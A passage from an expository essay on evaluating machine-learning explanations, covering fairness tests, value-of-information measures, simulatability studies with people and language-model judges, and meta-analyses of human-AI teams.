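If they are, the model passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small. When several outcomes are acceptable, the analyst ranks all the losses for each person and tests whether the unacceptable outcome tends to rank worst.

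Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but failed when it was race, recorded as white or non-white. For 91% of the students, race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes.

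However, 93% of the students were white, and this makes race easy to predict for anyone. If a share p of people have some outcome, and a model knows nothing except that share, its average loss on the measure used here is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A model that knows only the share of students with an outcome has a log loss of about 0.69 when half of them have it, as with above-median grades, but only 0.25 when 93% do. A model with no information about individual students could therefore appear to predict race much better than grades. Coston introduced the calibration step partly to prevent distortions from unequal shares, but it doesn't remove this one. Comparing each loss with the loss of the share-only model would be fairer.

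There is still good reason to worry about the law school model. Its AUC was higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63), and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The problem matters more for a second model, which Coston had trained to conceal race. That model's score correlated only 0.10 with race, down from 0.39, yet it failed the test just as clearly.

Coston also tested whether the COMPAS scores predict a new arrest better than they predict being under 25. The scores failed, which might mean that they do little more than identify young defendants. But the test was again biased towards failure, because fewer defendants were under 25 than were rearrested. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for a new arrest and 0.69 for age. The scores also narrowly failed when the test used race instead of age, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

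Even with a fairer comparison, the test can only rule out wrong targets that someone has suspected and measured. A model can also pass if the outcome treated as acceptable is a poor choice, such as arrests instead of crimes.

### What has to come from outside the model

An explanation works best on faults that appear as a link between a feature and the output, as when a model predicts hip fractures from the type of scanner. A radiologist will object to that link if the explanation shows it. An explanation helps much less when the features are sensible but the label is wrong. Someone then has to measure another outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' chronic conditions. The model also contains no information about how bad each kind of mistake is for its users, so they have to supply that themselves.

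Faults are hardest to find when they concern what would happen under a different decision. Hospital records could not show how asthma patients would fare at home, and Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to send patients home at random. They suggested a trial that would give the model's advice to only some doctors, then compare how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients did. Such a trial could reveal a dangerous pattern that nobody had noticed or understood, but only after it had affected real patients. The doctors who read the asthma rule recognized the danger before the model had advised anyone.

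## How can the worth of an explanation be measured?

The asthma rule was valuable to the pneumonia project because it changed which model the researchers chose for patients. Most explanations have less obvious effects. Researchers have tried three main ways to measure an explanation's worth: how much it reduces uncertainty, how well it lets a person predict the model's behavior, and how much it improves decisions. An explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

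### The value of information

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores a fixed amount, here 0.5.

Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. If the doctor knows nothing else, a biopsy has an expected payoff of 0.3, so she should skip it and get 0.5. Now suppose she can also see which of two groups a patient belongs to. One group contains a quarter of the patients, and 90% of them are ill. The other contains the rest, and 10% of them are ill. She does a biopsy only in the first group, and her expected payoff is

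0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The best achievable payoff has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, so the value of information of knowing the group is 0.1. In general, write R(V) for the highest expected payoff anyone could reach with information V:

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, S) | V ] ].

As before, a is an action, S the true state and u the payoff. The value of V is then R(V) − R(nothing).

Suppose the doctor can't see the group but sees an explanation that flags 60% of patients, including the whole high-risk quarter. About 43% of the flagged patients are ill, compared with 10% of the others. A biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above 50%, so she never does one, and the flag on its own is worth nothing. If the explanation flagged only 40% of patients, still including the whole high-risk quarter, 60% of them would be ill and the flag would be worth 0.04.

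### Reducing uncertainty

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question equals the log loss, with base-2 logarithms, of a model that always predicts the overall frequency of "yes". It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The doctor starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient is ill. Knowing the group removes 0.41 bits on average, and knowing the flag removes 0.10. By this measure the flag is about a quarter as good as the group, although it can't change any decision.

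*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two measures are related. Mutual information is the value of information in one task, where a person states a probability and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Any useful shift in belief reduces this penalty, whereas in the biopsy decision a shift matters only if it moves the probability across 50%.

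Researchers who study explanations usually apply mutual information to the model's output rather than to the disease. *Learning to Explain* (2018) uses it to choose, for each case, the few input features that carry the most information about the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calculates the fraction of uncertainty about a language model's behaviour that an explanation removes. It mainly counts the five most important words in each explanation, because people tend to focus on a few causes of an event.

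Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, also take into account what the user knows already. Their measure is

I(explanation; prediction | user's knowledge),

the amount by which an explanation reduces the uncertainty that this user still has about the prediction. Telling a doctor the patient's group would score zero if she knew it already. The measure has an awkward consequence, because an explanation that merely repeated the prediction would get the highest possible score. Jung and Nardelli consider only certain kinds of explanation, such as a short list of input features, which rules this out. They also need a mathematical description of the user's knowledge. In their test, on aerial photographs of Helsinki, the "user" was a formula that averaged the brightness of nearby pixels.

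### Predicting the model

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

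The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as stand-ins. When Hong and Roth did this, the explanations seemed far more useful than they had with people, raising a stronger judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker judge's by about 31. The judges could decline to guess, and part of the gain may have come from their doing so less often once they had an explanation. On questions that people had also answered, the language-model judge made the same guess as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with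 the 50% expected from a coin toss.

A stand-in can also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose the test cases so that each classifier was right on half of them, so a stand-in that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Without any explanation, and given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so, they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

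Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. In one task, the classifier sorted biographies by profession. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods got the same average score.

An earlier remedy replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the stand-in would need the explanation. Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only linked each label to its original name. It beat all the real explanation methods, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

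Evidence on language models' explanations of their own answers is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model evaluated, such explanations helped another model predict the explainer's answers to related questions. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for predicting odd behaviour and mistakes. They also trained models to explain themselves better, but the new explanations helped only weak predictors. Strong predictors did worse with them, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

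Simulatability is a good measure for the compliance officer, who is asking about the model itself. It is a poor one for a doctor who already has the model's prediction and needs to know whether to act on it, because she could learn to predict the model perfectly without learning when it is wrong.

### Performance before and after

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, proposed an early measure based on performance. They compare an explanation method to a teacher, whose quality a parent could judge by testing a student before and after the lesson. The student can be a person or a simple model. A method is δ-interpretable if

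error after ≤ δ × error before.

A smaller δ is better, and a δ above 1 means the student got worse. A simple model has to remain the same kind of model. A linear formula, for example, can change its weights but can't become a neural network.

Dhurandhar and colleagues showed an engineer at a semiconductor factory a list of at most four rules learned from production data. The engineer used it to find and fix a problem with gas flows, and the share of silicon wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. The error fell from 20% to 19%, so δ is 19/20, or 0.95. In another case, 47 students judged from symptoms whether a patient had a certain disease. Students with one kind of rule set got 97% right, and students with another kind got 82%. Dhurandhar and colleagues give the first kind a δ of 0.06 and the second a δ of 0.36.

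The second case has a weak baseline, because nobody had tested the students without rules and the "before" figure is the 50% that guessing would produce. The factory example has no comparison group, so the yield might have changed for other reasons. A more basic limitation of the definition itself is that δ doesn't show how much improvement was possible. If the best attainable yield was 81%, the engineer learned everything the data could teach him, but if it was 95%, he missed most of it.

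### The limit set by an ideal reasoner

Guo and colleagues define this missing limit by imagining an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related, updates her beliefs correctly and always picks the best action. With the same information, no real person can do better on average. They prove that an explanation is worthless to her if she already has the model's input and its prediction.

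The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One piece of information is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps with random noise, without knowing anything more about the true state. The flag in the biopsy example could be a garbling of the patient's group. Someone who knew the groups could produce it by flagging everyone in the high-risk quarter and a random 35 of every 75 other patients. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the relevant part of the theorem, that garbling can't raise the best expected payoff in any decision problem.

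An explanation of the usual kind is something that software computes from an input and a prediction. Anyone who has both could in principle compute it herself, so it is a garbling of what she has. It can't hurt her either, since she can ignore it. Therefore

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction).

The prediction is likewise redundant for an ideal doctor who can see everything the model used. With the patient's full record, she would have no use for the model.

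Guo and colleagues conclude that expecting explanations to help people means assuming that people fall short of this ideal. Few people would dispute this assumption. Someone who has the number 8,633 has all the information needed to find its prime factors, but most people would still find it helpful to be told that the factors are 89 and 97.

They describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who could benefit from an explanation. One sees only a blurred version of the input, like a doctor who can't make out everything in an X-ray, and may find the explanation easier to use than the input. The other has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action. An explanation may help her judge whether the model's prediction is correct, and so when to follow it.

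### What the ideal reasoner already knows

The ideal reasoner's most unrealistic advantage is that she knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. Real users often want an explanation because they don't know this.

Suppose everyone in the high-risk quarter has an unusual pattern in their blood tests. A doctor can see the pattern but has never learned what it means, so she assumes a 30% risk for every patient and does no biopsies. An explanation shows her that the model estimates a 90% risk for patients with the pattern. If the model is right, her expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the explanation contains no new facts about any patient.

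This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which applies only once the doctor knows how the pattern and the disease are related. This doctor didn't know that, and she couldn't have worked it out from a patient's record and a prediction. Once she learned it, she could also use it on later patients without the model, and a measure based on single decisions would miss that benefit. But if the model is wrong, she would learn something false.

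Guo and colleagues also consider someone who knows nothing about these relations. They argue that she has no basis for judging a prediction or an explanation, and that an explanation can help her only if it directly contains information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Most users probably know some of the relations but not all, like the doctors who questioned the asthma rule.

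The result also assumes that the user has all of the model's inputs. If the model uses a laboratory value that the doctor hasn't seen, an explanation could help even an ideal reasoner by revealing that value.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues use the ideal reasoner to define three values. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the available facts about each case. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is the change in people's average payoff when they receive the explanation, and researchers can measure this change in a randomized experiment.

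To calculate the second value for the biopsy example, suppose doctors without an explanation biopsy 80% of the high-risk quarter and 20% of the other patients. Their expected payoff is 0.52. Suppose also that when they see the flag, they biopsy everyone it marks.

| Value | How to calculate it | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Best payoff with all the facts, minus best payoff with none | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
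| Human-complementary | Best payoff with all the facts, minus best payoff knowing only the doctors' decisions | 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 |
| Behavioural | Doctors' payoff with the explanation, minus their payoff without it | 0.46 − 0.52 = −0.06 |

The doctors have made themselves worse off than if they had never done a biopsy. If they instead biopsy only flagged patients whom they would have chosen anyway, their expected payoff rises to about 0.55, assuming that the flags on low-risk patients are unrelated to the doctors' own mistakes. The flag is therefore worth about 0.03 when combined with their judgement, although it is worth nothing alone.

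The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation, and Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage. If even an ideal reasoner would gain little from telling cases apart, researchers should choose another task before they test any explanation on people.

The human-complementary value gives people credit for any information their decisions contain, even if they use it badly. A doctor who was wrong about every patient would get full credit, since an ideal reasoner could do the opposite and be right. The measure can also overstate what a doctor has left to learn, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how sure she was. She may do a biopsy on two patients while knowing that one is far more likely to be ill than the other.

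All three values depend on the payoffs. If the payoff for skipping a biopsy were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the flag would be worth 0.02 on its own. When the payoffs are uncertain, as when doctors weigh a missed illness differently for younger and older patients, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a person might change her action. An explanation that does at least as well as another at every threshold is at least as good for any decision about the same yes-or-no question. They also suggest reporting the lowest value across all thresholds, but this seems too strict, because even knowing the patient's group would score zero. It wouldn't change the decision of anyone whose threshold was below 10% or above 90%.

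### Two demonstrations

Guo and colleagues applied the first two values to real chest X-rays and hospital records. They used blood tests to determine which patients had heart dysfunction, and kept the biopsy payoffs as an illustration. Every X-ray is unique, so an ideal reasoner who had studied these same records would seem to know every diagnosis perfectly. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases into clusters and checked the results on held-out patients.

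The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline payoff, so there was room for an explanation to help. The study then compared four kinds of explanation. Two scored the importance of input features, and the other two showed a similar patient, with either the same prediction or a different one. The similar patients carried more information about the disease than the importance scores did, but all four kinds carried much less than the full set of facts.

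The human part of this demonstration is weak because no doctor had made these biopsy decisions. Guo and colleagues derived them from radiologists' reports with simple rules. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the derived decisions captured almost none of the possible gain. This probably reflects the rules more than the radiologists. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the reports themselves, from the same database, and found that the reports contained useful information that five image models had not captured.

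The second demonstration was an audit of a model's training data. Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the models at random to continue the text. The judge saw the comment and its continuation and had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. Some judges also saw descriptions of the one to five most important sparse autoencoder features, the kind of internal pattern that Friedman and colleagues describe with rules.

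With three features, an ideal reasoner could do almost as well as the task allowed. The actual judge gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points of accuracy from three, and 4 from five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge failed to use much of the available information, and they suggest training as a remedy. They also used their method to reanalyse two earlier experiments with people.

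The judge in the audit was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the features. The "behavioural value" therefore describes Qwen's responses, and Hong and Roth's results suggest that people might respond quite differently. Qwen was told to act as a security analyst only when it saw features. This probably made little difference, since a single feature with the same instructions had no effect.

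The claim that explanations are redundant for an ideal reasoner also doesn't hold for an audit, because the unknown state is a fact about the model itself. Two models could continue a comment identically while their internal activity differed. A description of that activity could then help even someone who had the comment, the continuation and unlimited time to think.

### Information the person lacks

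An explanation is most valuable when it contains something the person doesn't already know. Amin and colleagues call the value it adds the marginal value of information. If H is what the person knows and A is what she gets from a model, this marginal value is R(H, A) − R(H).

A model's information can be worth far more when combined with a person's own information than it is alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one of them is consulted and flags the patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case, in which the answer is "yes" exactly when two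 random bits differ, so knowing one bit doesn't help predict the answer but knowing both determines it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested whether this idea could improve explanations. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, so that people couldn't make sense of them. One model used all six features and another used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that both models were about equally accurate.

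Some participants also saw Shapley values, which measure how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Others saw the same values with highlights on the features that gave the model information people tended to lack. The researchers had identified these features from an earlier group's guesses.

With the six-feature model, participants who saw only the prediction reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Ordinary Shapley values made no real difference, at 5.88 points, but the highlights raised the reduction to 6.94. With the four-feature model, the highlights gave a reduction of only 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 over all three displays, so they seem to have done some harm when the model had less to add. Guo, Wu and colleagues designed the task so that the model would have information that people lacked, and they describe it as a proof of concept. In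 practice, someone would first have to find out what information a model's users lack.

Earlier data on deepfake videos suggest that people often miss useful information even with help. Guo, Wu and colleagues estimate that a detection model's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in that task, while people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%. A flickering face was one clue that the model used well and people used badly, and an explanation could easily point it out.

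New information can also make people's decisions worse. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and similar losses, the benefit of a model's advice equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. They study people who treat the advice as independent of what they already know, and so count shared evidence twice.

Suppose a doctor estimates some quantity from eight equally reliable measurements, which reduce her expected squared error from 1 to 0.5. A model reports an estimate based on four such measurements, three of which she already has. If she combined the two estimates perfectly, her error would fall to 0.489, but if she counts the shared measurements twice, it rises to 0.52. If the model had instead used eight measurements, six of them shared, her error would stay at 0.5 despite the double-counting. In Amin and colleagues' analysis, a weak model harms someone who double-counts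 whenever she already has more than half of its information, while a strong enough model still helps her.

An explanation could correct this mistake. If it listed the model's four measurements, the doctor could add the new one to her own eight, and her error would fall to 0.471. That is lower than even an ideal reasoner could achieve with the model's estimate alone, because the explanation would give her a measurement she had never seen.

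## Do people decide better when they are given explanations?

Most explanations can help only people who can read them, and the layout affects how easy they are to read. For example, the bank's single rule about missed payments and debt can be shown as a decision tree or a decision table. The tree branches first on missed payments and then on debt. The table has a row for each of the four combinations of answers, with the prediction at the end of the row.

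In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and rule lists by asking inexperienced students questions about them. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables, and that larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. The students also found classifying a new case considerably easier than answering logical questions about a model, such as whether it supports a general claim. A full table doubles in length with each added yes-or-no condition, so its advantage probably applies only to short rule sets.

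People rarely misread very simple rules. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four simplified forms of models for loans and online shopping fraud, including point scores, a "directional" rule and a formula that multiplies features together. People correctly identified how a given condition would affect the prediction in 92% to 100% of responses. Finance and risk professionals preferred the directional rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers preferred a points-based form in 72% of theirs.

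People don't necessarily prefer shorter rules, either. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people, who mostly compared a shorter rule with a longer one and said which was more plausible. The researchers chose topics, such as traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities, where people could understand a rule without knowing whether it was true. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and people preferred longer ones for two of the four topics.

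Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore separate comprehensibility from plausibility. They measure comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model, and they define plausibility as how readily people accept it. In earlier work, people found it plausible that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They were much less convinced by a rule about cities with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, although it also fitted the data and anyone could apply it.

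### Predicting a model and changing its answer

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave people a harder task. They trained one neural network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and another to rate wines as low or high quality, each from six attributes. They then imitated each network with a small decision tree and with a weighted sum. Each of 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of the two, and predicted the network's output for 40 cases. The explanation was on the screen for some cases, and participants had to remember it for the others.

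With the tree on the screen, people correctly predicted the mushroom network's output 78.7% of the time and the wine network's 74.8%. From memory, they scored 63.9% for both. Guessing would have given 50%. The researchers chose cases where the tree matched the network 90% of the time, so someone who applied the tree perfectly would have scored about 90%.

People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on the screen, which suggests that weights are easier to remember than rules. They scored 72.3% from memory on wine, well above the people who had learned the tree, but only 65.6% on mushrooms, even with the weights in view. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the low mushroom score partly to less linear relationships in that data. Neither format was better overall. A larger tree or a longer sum made no significant difference, although the larger tree was only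 one level deeper.

These scores probably flatter the general public. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension test after the tutorial, and the researchers excluded them.

In the second half of the experiment, participants had to change the network's output by changing one attribute. A refused loan applicant faces much the same task. On wine, participants shown the weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those shown the tree. On mushrooms, the format made no significant difference.

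The tree may have done badly on wine because it gives exact thresholds. People who had seen it made smaller changes, probably because they remembered a threshold and moved the value just past it. But the network's prediction could change at a different value from the tree's. In the same way, an applicant who understood a bank's extracted rules perfectly could reduce her debt to just below their limit, and the network could still reject her.

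Rawshan and colleagues also built a simulated user that chooses among reasoning strategies by weighing accuracy against time. Its results suggest that people changed whichever attribute came to mind in about 43% of attempts with the tree. The simulation reproduced average accuracy fairly well, but the researchers had fitted it to the same participants' answers, so the match is weak evidence about how people reasoned.

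### Teams of people and AI

None of these studies asked people to make a decision of their own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments in which people did a task with an AI system's help. It screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Many tested several conditions, so the analysis contains 370 effect sizes. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

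To compare tasks with different scoring, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

g = (average score of teams − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever member did better alone (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score about 6 points more than people alone and about 2 points less than its better member alone.

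The average hides large differences. The table compares the teams with the better of the two alone.

| Effect sizes included | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI when alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

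Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's would have scored between 73% and 81% on the bird task, so people must have been good at telling when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI on it, which seems likely, though they did not test it directly.

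Neither an explanation from the AI nor a statement of its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these and more on which parts of a task people and AI should each do. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but not statistically significant.

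This is good evidence that adding an explanation does not reliably help, but weaker evidence that explanations never help, since the experiments with and without them also differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. The pooled experiments also stop in mid-2023, and fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes came from creative tasks, for which many people now use language models.

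Guerdan and colleagues found that most experiments of this kind treat the recorded label as the right answer, so some of the teams' losses could also come from people pursuing aims that the label leaves out. This seems unlikely for bird photographs but quite possible for tasks that call for subjective judgement, such as rating how toxic a comment is.

### Real and random highlights

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments that show how much the effect of explanations can vary. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model, others saw two similar reviews, and others saw highlights on random words.

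| What people saw | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on influential words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Highlights on random words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

All three helped, even though random highlights contain no information about the review or the model. Random highlights produced 70% of the gain from real highlights, and the two intervals overlap so much that the remaining difference could be due to chance.

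One possible reason is that people who see an explanation trust the model more. In the other hotel-review task, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Someone who adopted the AI's answer in an extra 39% of cases, chosen at random, would gain 7 points without learning anything. Highlights of any kind may also make people read more carefully. The accuracy figures alone can't separate these reasons, but the difference matters because extra trust would do harm if the model were worse than its user.

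Guo and colleagues note that people did poorly at this task unaided, with decisions that contained only about a fifth of the information value available to an ideal reasoner. This left room for improvement, but it does not explain why meaningless highlights produced so much of the improvement. Without the random condition, a researcher might easily have concluded that people had learned from the model's reasons.

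In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. One kind of explanation covered the model's more likely answer, another covered both possible answers, and a third switched between these two approaches depending on the case. A fourth kind came from human experts. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

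| What the explanation covered | Books | Beers |
|---|---|---|
| The likelier answer | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Both answers | 0 (−1 to 1.4) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| One or both, depending on the case | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Experts' explanations | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The only clear effect is that people decided slightly worse on beer reviews when they saw reasons for both answers. Guo and colleagues calculated how much information the explanations could add to what people's decisions already contained, which is part of the explanations' human-complementary value. The amount was close to zero for every kind of explanation except the first, which could add information only on books. Most people can tell whether a review is favourable, so an explanation that points to the favourable words adds little.

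Their claim that this calculation would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the experiment seems too strong. By their own account, an explanation with no new information can still help people use the information they already have, and the calculation leaves out this kind of help. But it requires only a small group of people who make the decisions without explanations, and the researchers would at least have learned from it that their explanations gave people no new information.

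### When understanding and decisions come apart

The random highlights improved decisions without improving anyone's understanding of the model. The reverse also happens. The wine tree helped people predict the network's output but was a poor guide to changing it. Buçinca and colleagues warn more generally, in the title of a 2020 paper that Guo and colleagues cite, that proxy tasks and subjective measures "can be misleading" in evaluating explainable AI. Predicting a model's output is a proxy task if the user's real task is to decide something else.

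Researchers disagree about what an explanation needs to improve decisions. Fok and Weld argue that it must let a person verify the AI's recommendation. The prime factors of a number do this, since anyone can multiply them to check the answer. Guo and colleagues reply that information can be useful without revealing whether a particular recommendation is right. For example, a doctor who is right for 75% of her patients might learn that the model is right for 60%. She can't use this figure to verify any single prediction, but it gives her a good reason to keep her own judgement when she and the model disagree.

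Guo and colleagues are right that verification isn't strictly necessary, but their example works by telling people how much to rely on the model in general. A person can do better than both the model and her own judgement only by knowing which cases to trust it on. The bird teams did this, apparently because people knew a lot about birds. An explanation that lets a person check a recommendation could give someone who knows less the same advantage.

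### Learning from a chess program

A more hopeful example comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, became much stronger than any human player. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for patterns corresponding to chess concepts new to people, and grandmasters then studied those concepts. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes these concepts as transferable to human players and lists the work among the cases where researchers turned an insight about a model into a specific action and tested the result.

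Chess grandmasters are experts, unlike the inexperienced students in Huysmans and colleagues' study, and would learn little from an explanation of ordinary tactics. Teaching them is therefore a good test of whether a model contains knowledge that experts lack. If they improved after studying the model's concepts, that would not prove the concepts were the cause, since strong players also improve by practicing on well-chosen positions. A comparison group that studied other positions would serve as a control, as the random highlights did for hotel reviews.

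The chess study also differs from most experiments on explanations in that a player who has learned a concept can use it later, in games where no computer is available. A person judging hotel reviews gets a new explanation with each prediction.

Chess also avoids most of the problems that separate a model's objective from its user's. AlphaZero learned to win games, which is also what a grandmaster wants. The result of a game measures that goal directly, and the rules don't change. A doctor who learned a new concept from a model trained to predict medical costs would have much less reason to apply it to her patients.

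### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the actions it makes possible. They call a finding about a model actionable if it guides a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that serves a purpose outside interpretability research. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested that the action works. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" would rank low on both. A robotics project they cite would rank near the top, because its researchers identified the training demonstrations that harmed a robot's learning and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

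One of their arguments concerns incentives. In most of machine learning, researchers have to beat earlier methods on a shared benchmark, but an interpretability paper can succeed because its method is new. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding is true of the model and not a product of the analysis. This argument has limits, because in the hotel review study people's decisions improved even when the highlights meant nothing. An application supports a finding only if it works better than the same procedure without the finding. In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to beat standard alternatives, which can be hard. On a benchmark they cite, ordinary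 prompting and additional training often controlled language models better than methods based on interpretability.

Orgad and colleagues don't think every study needs to produce an immediate benefit, and they call exploratory work imperative. Their example is a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues, which described the feed-forward layers of a language model as a kind of memory that stores values under keys. The study recommended no particular action, so a strict demand for results in 2021 would have counted against it. Other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned.

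Understanding can also be valuable apart from any later application. Breiman's statisticians wanted a true answer about nature. Guo and colleagues' framework can accommodate this, because the "action" in a decision task can be to state a belief, with a payoff for accuracy. But someone still has to specify in advance what the belief is about and how to check it, which is difficult when researchers don't yet know what they will find. For example, the doctors on the pneumonia project had no question about asthma until they read the rule.
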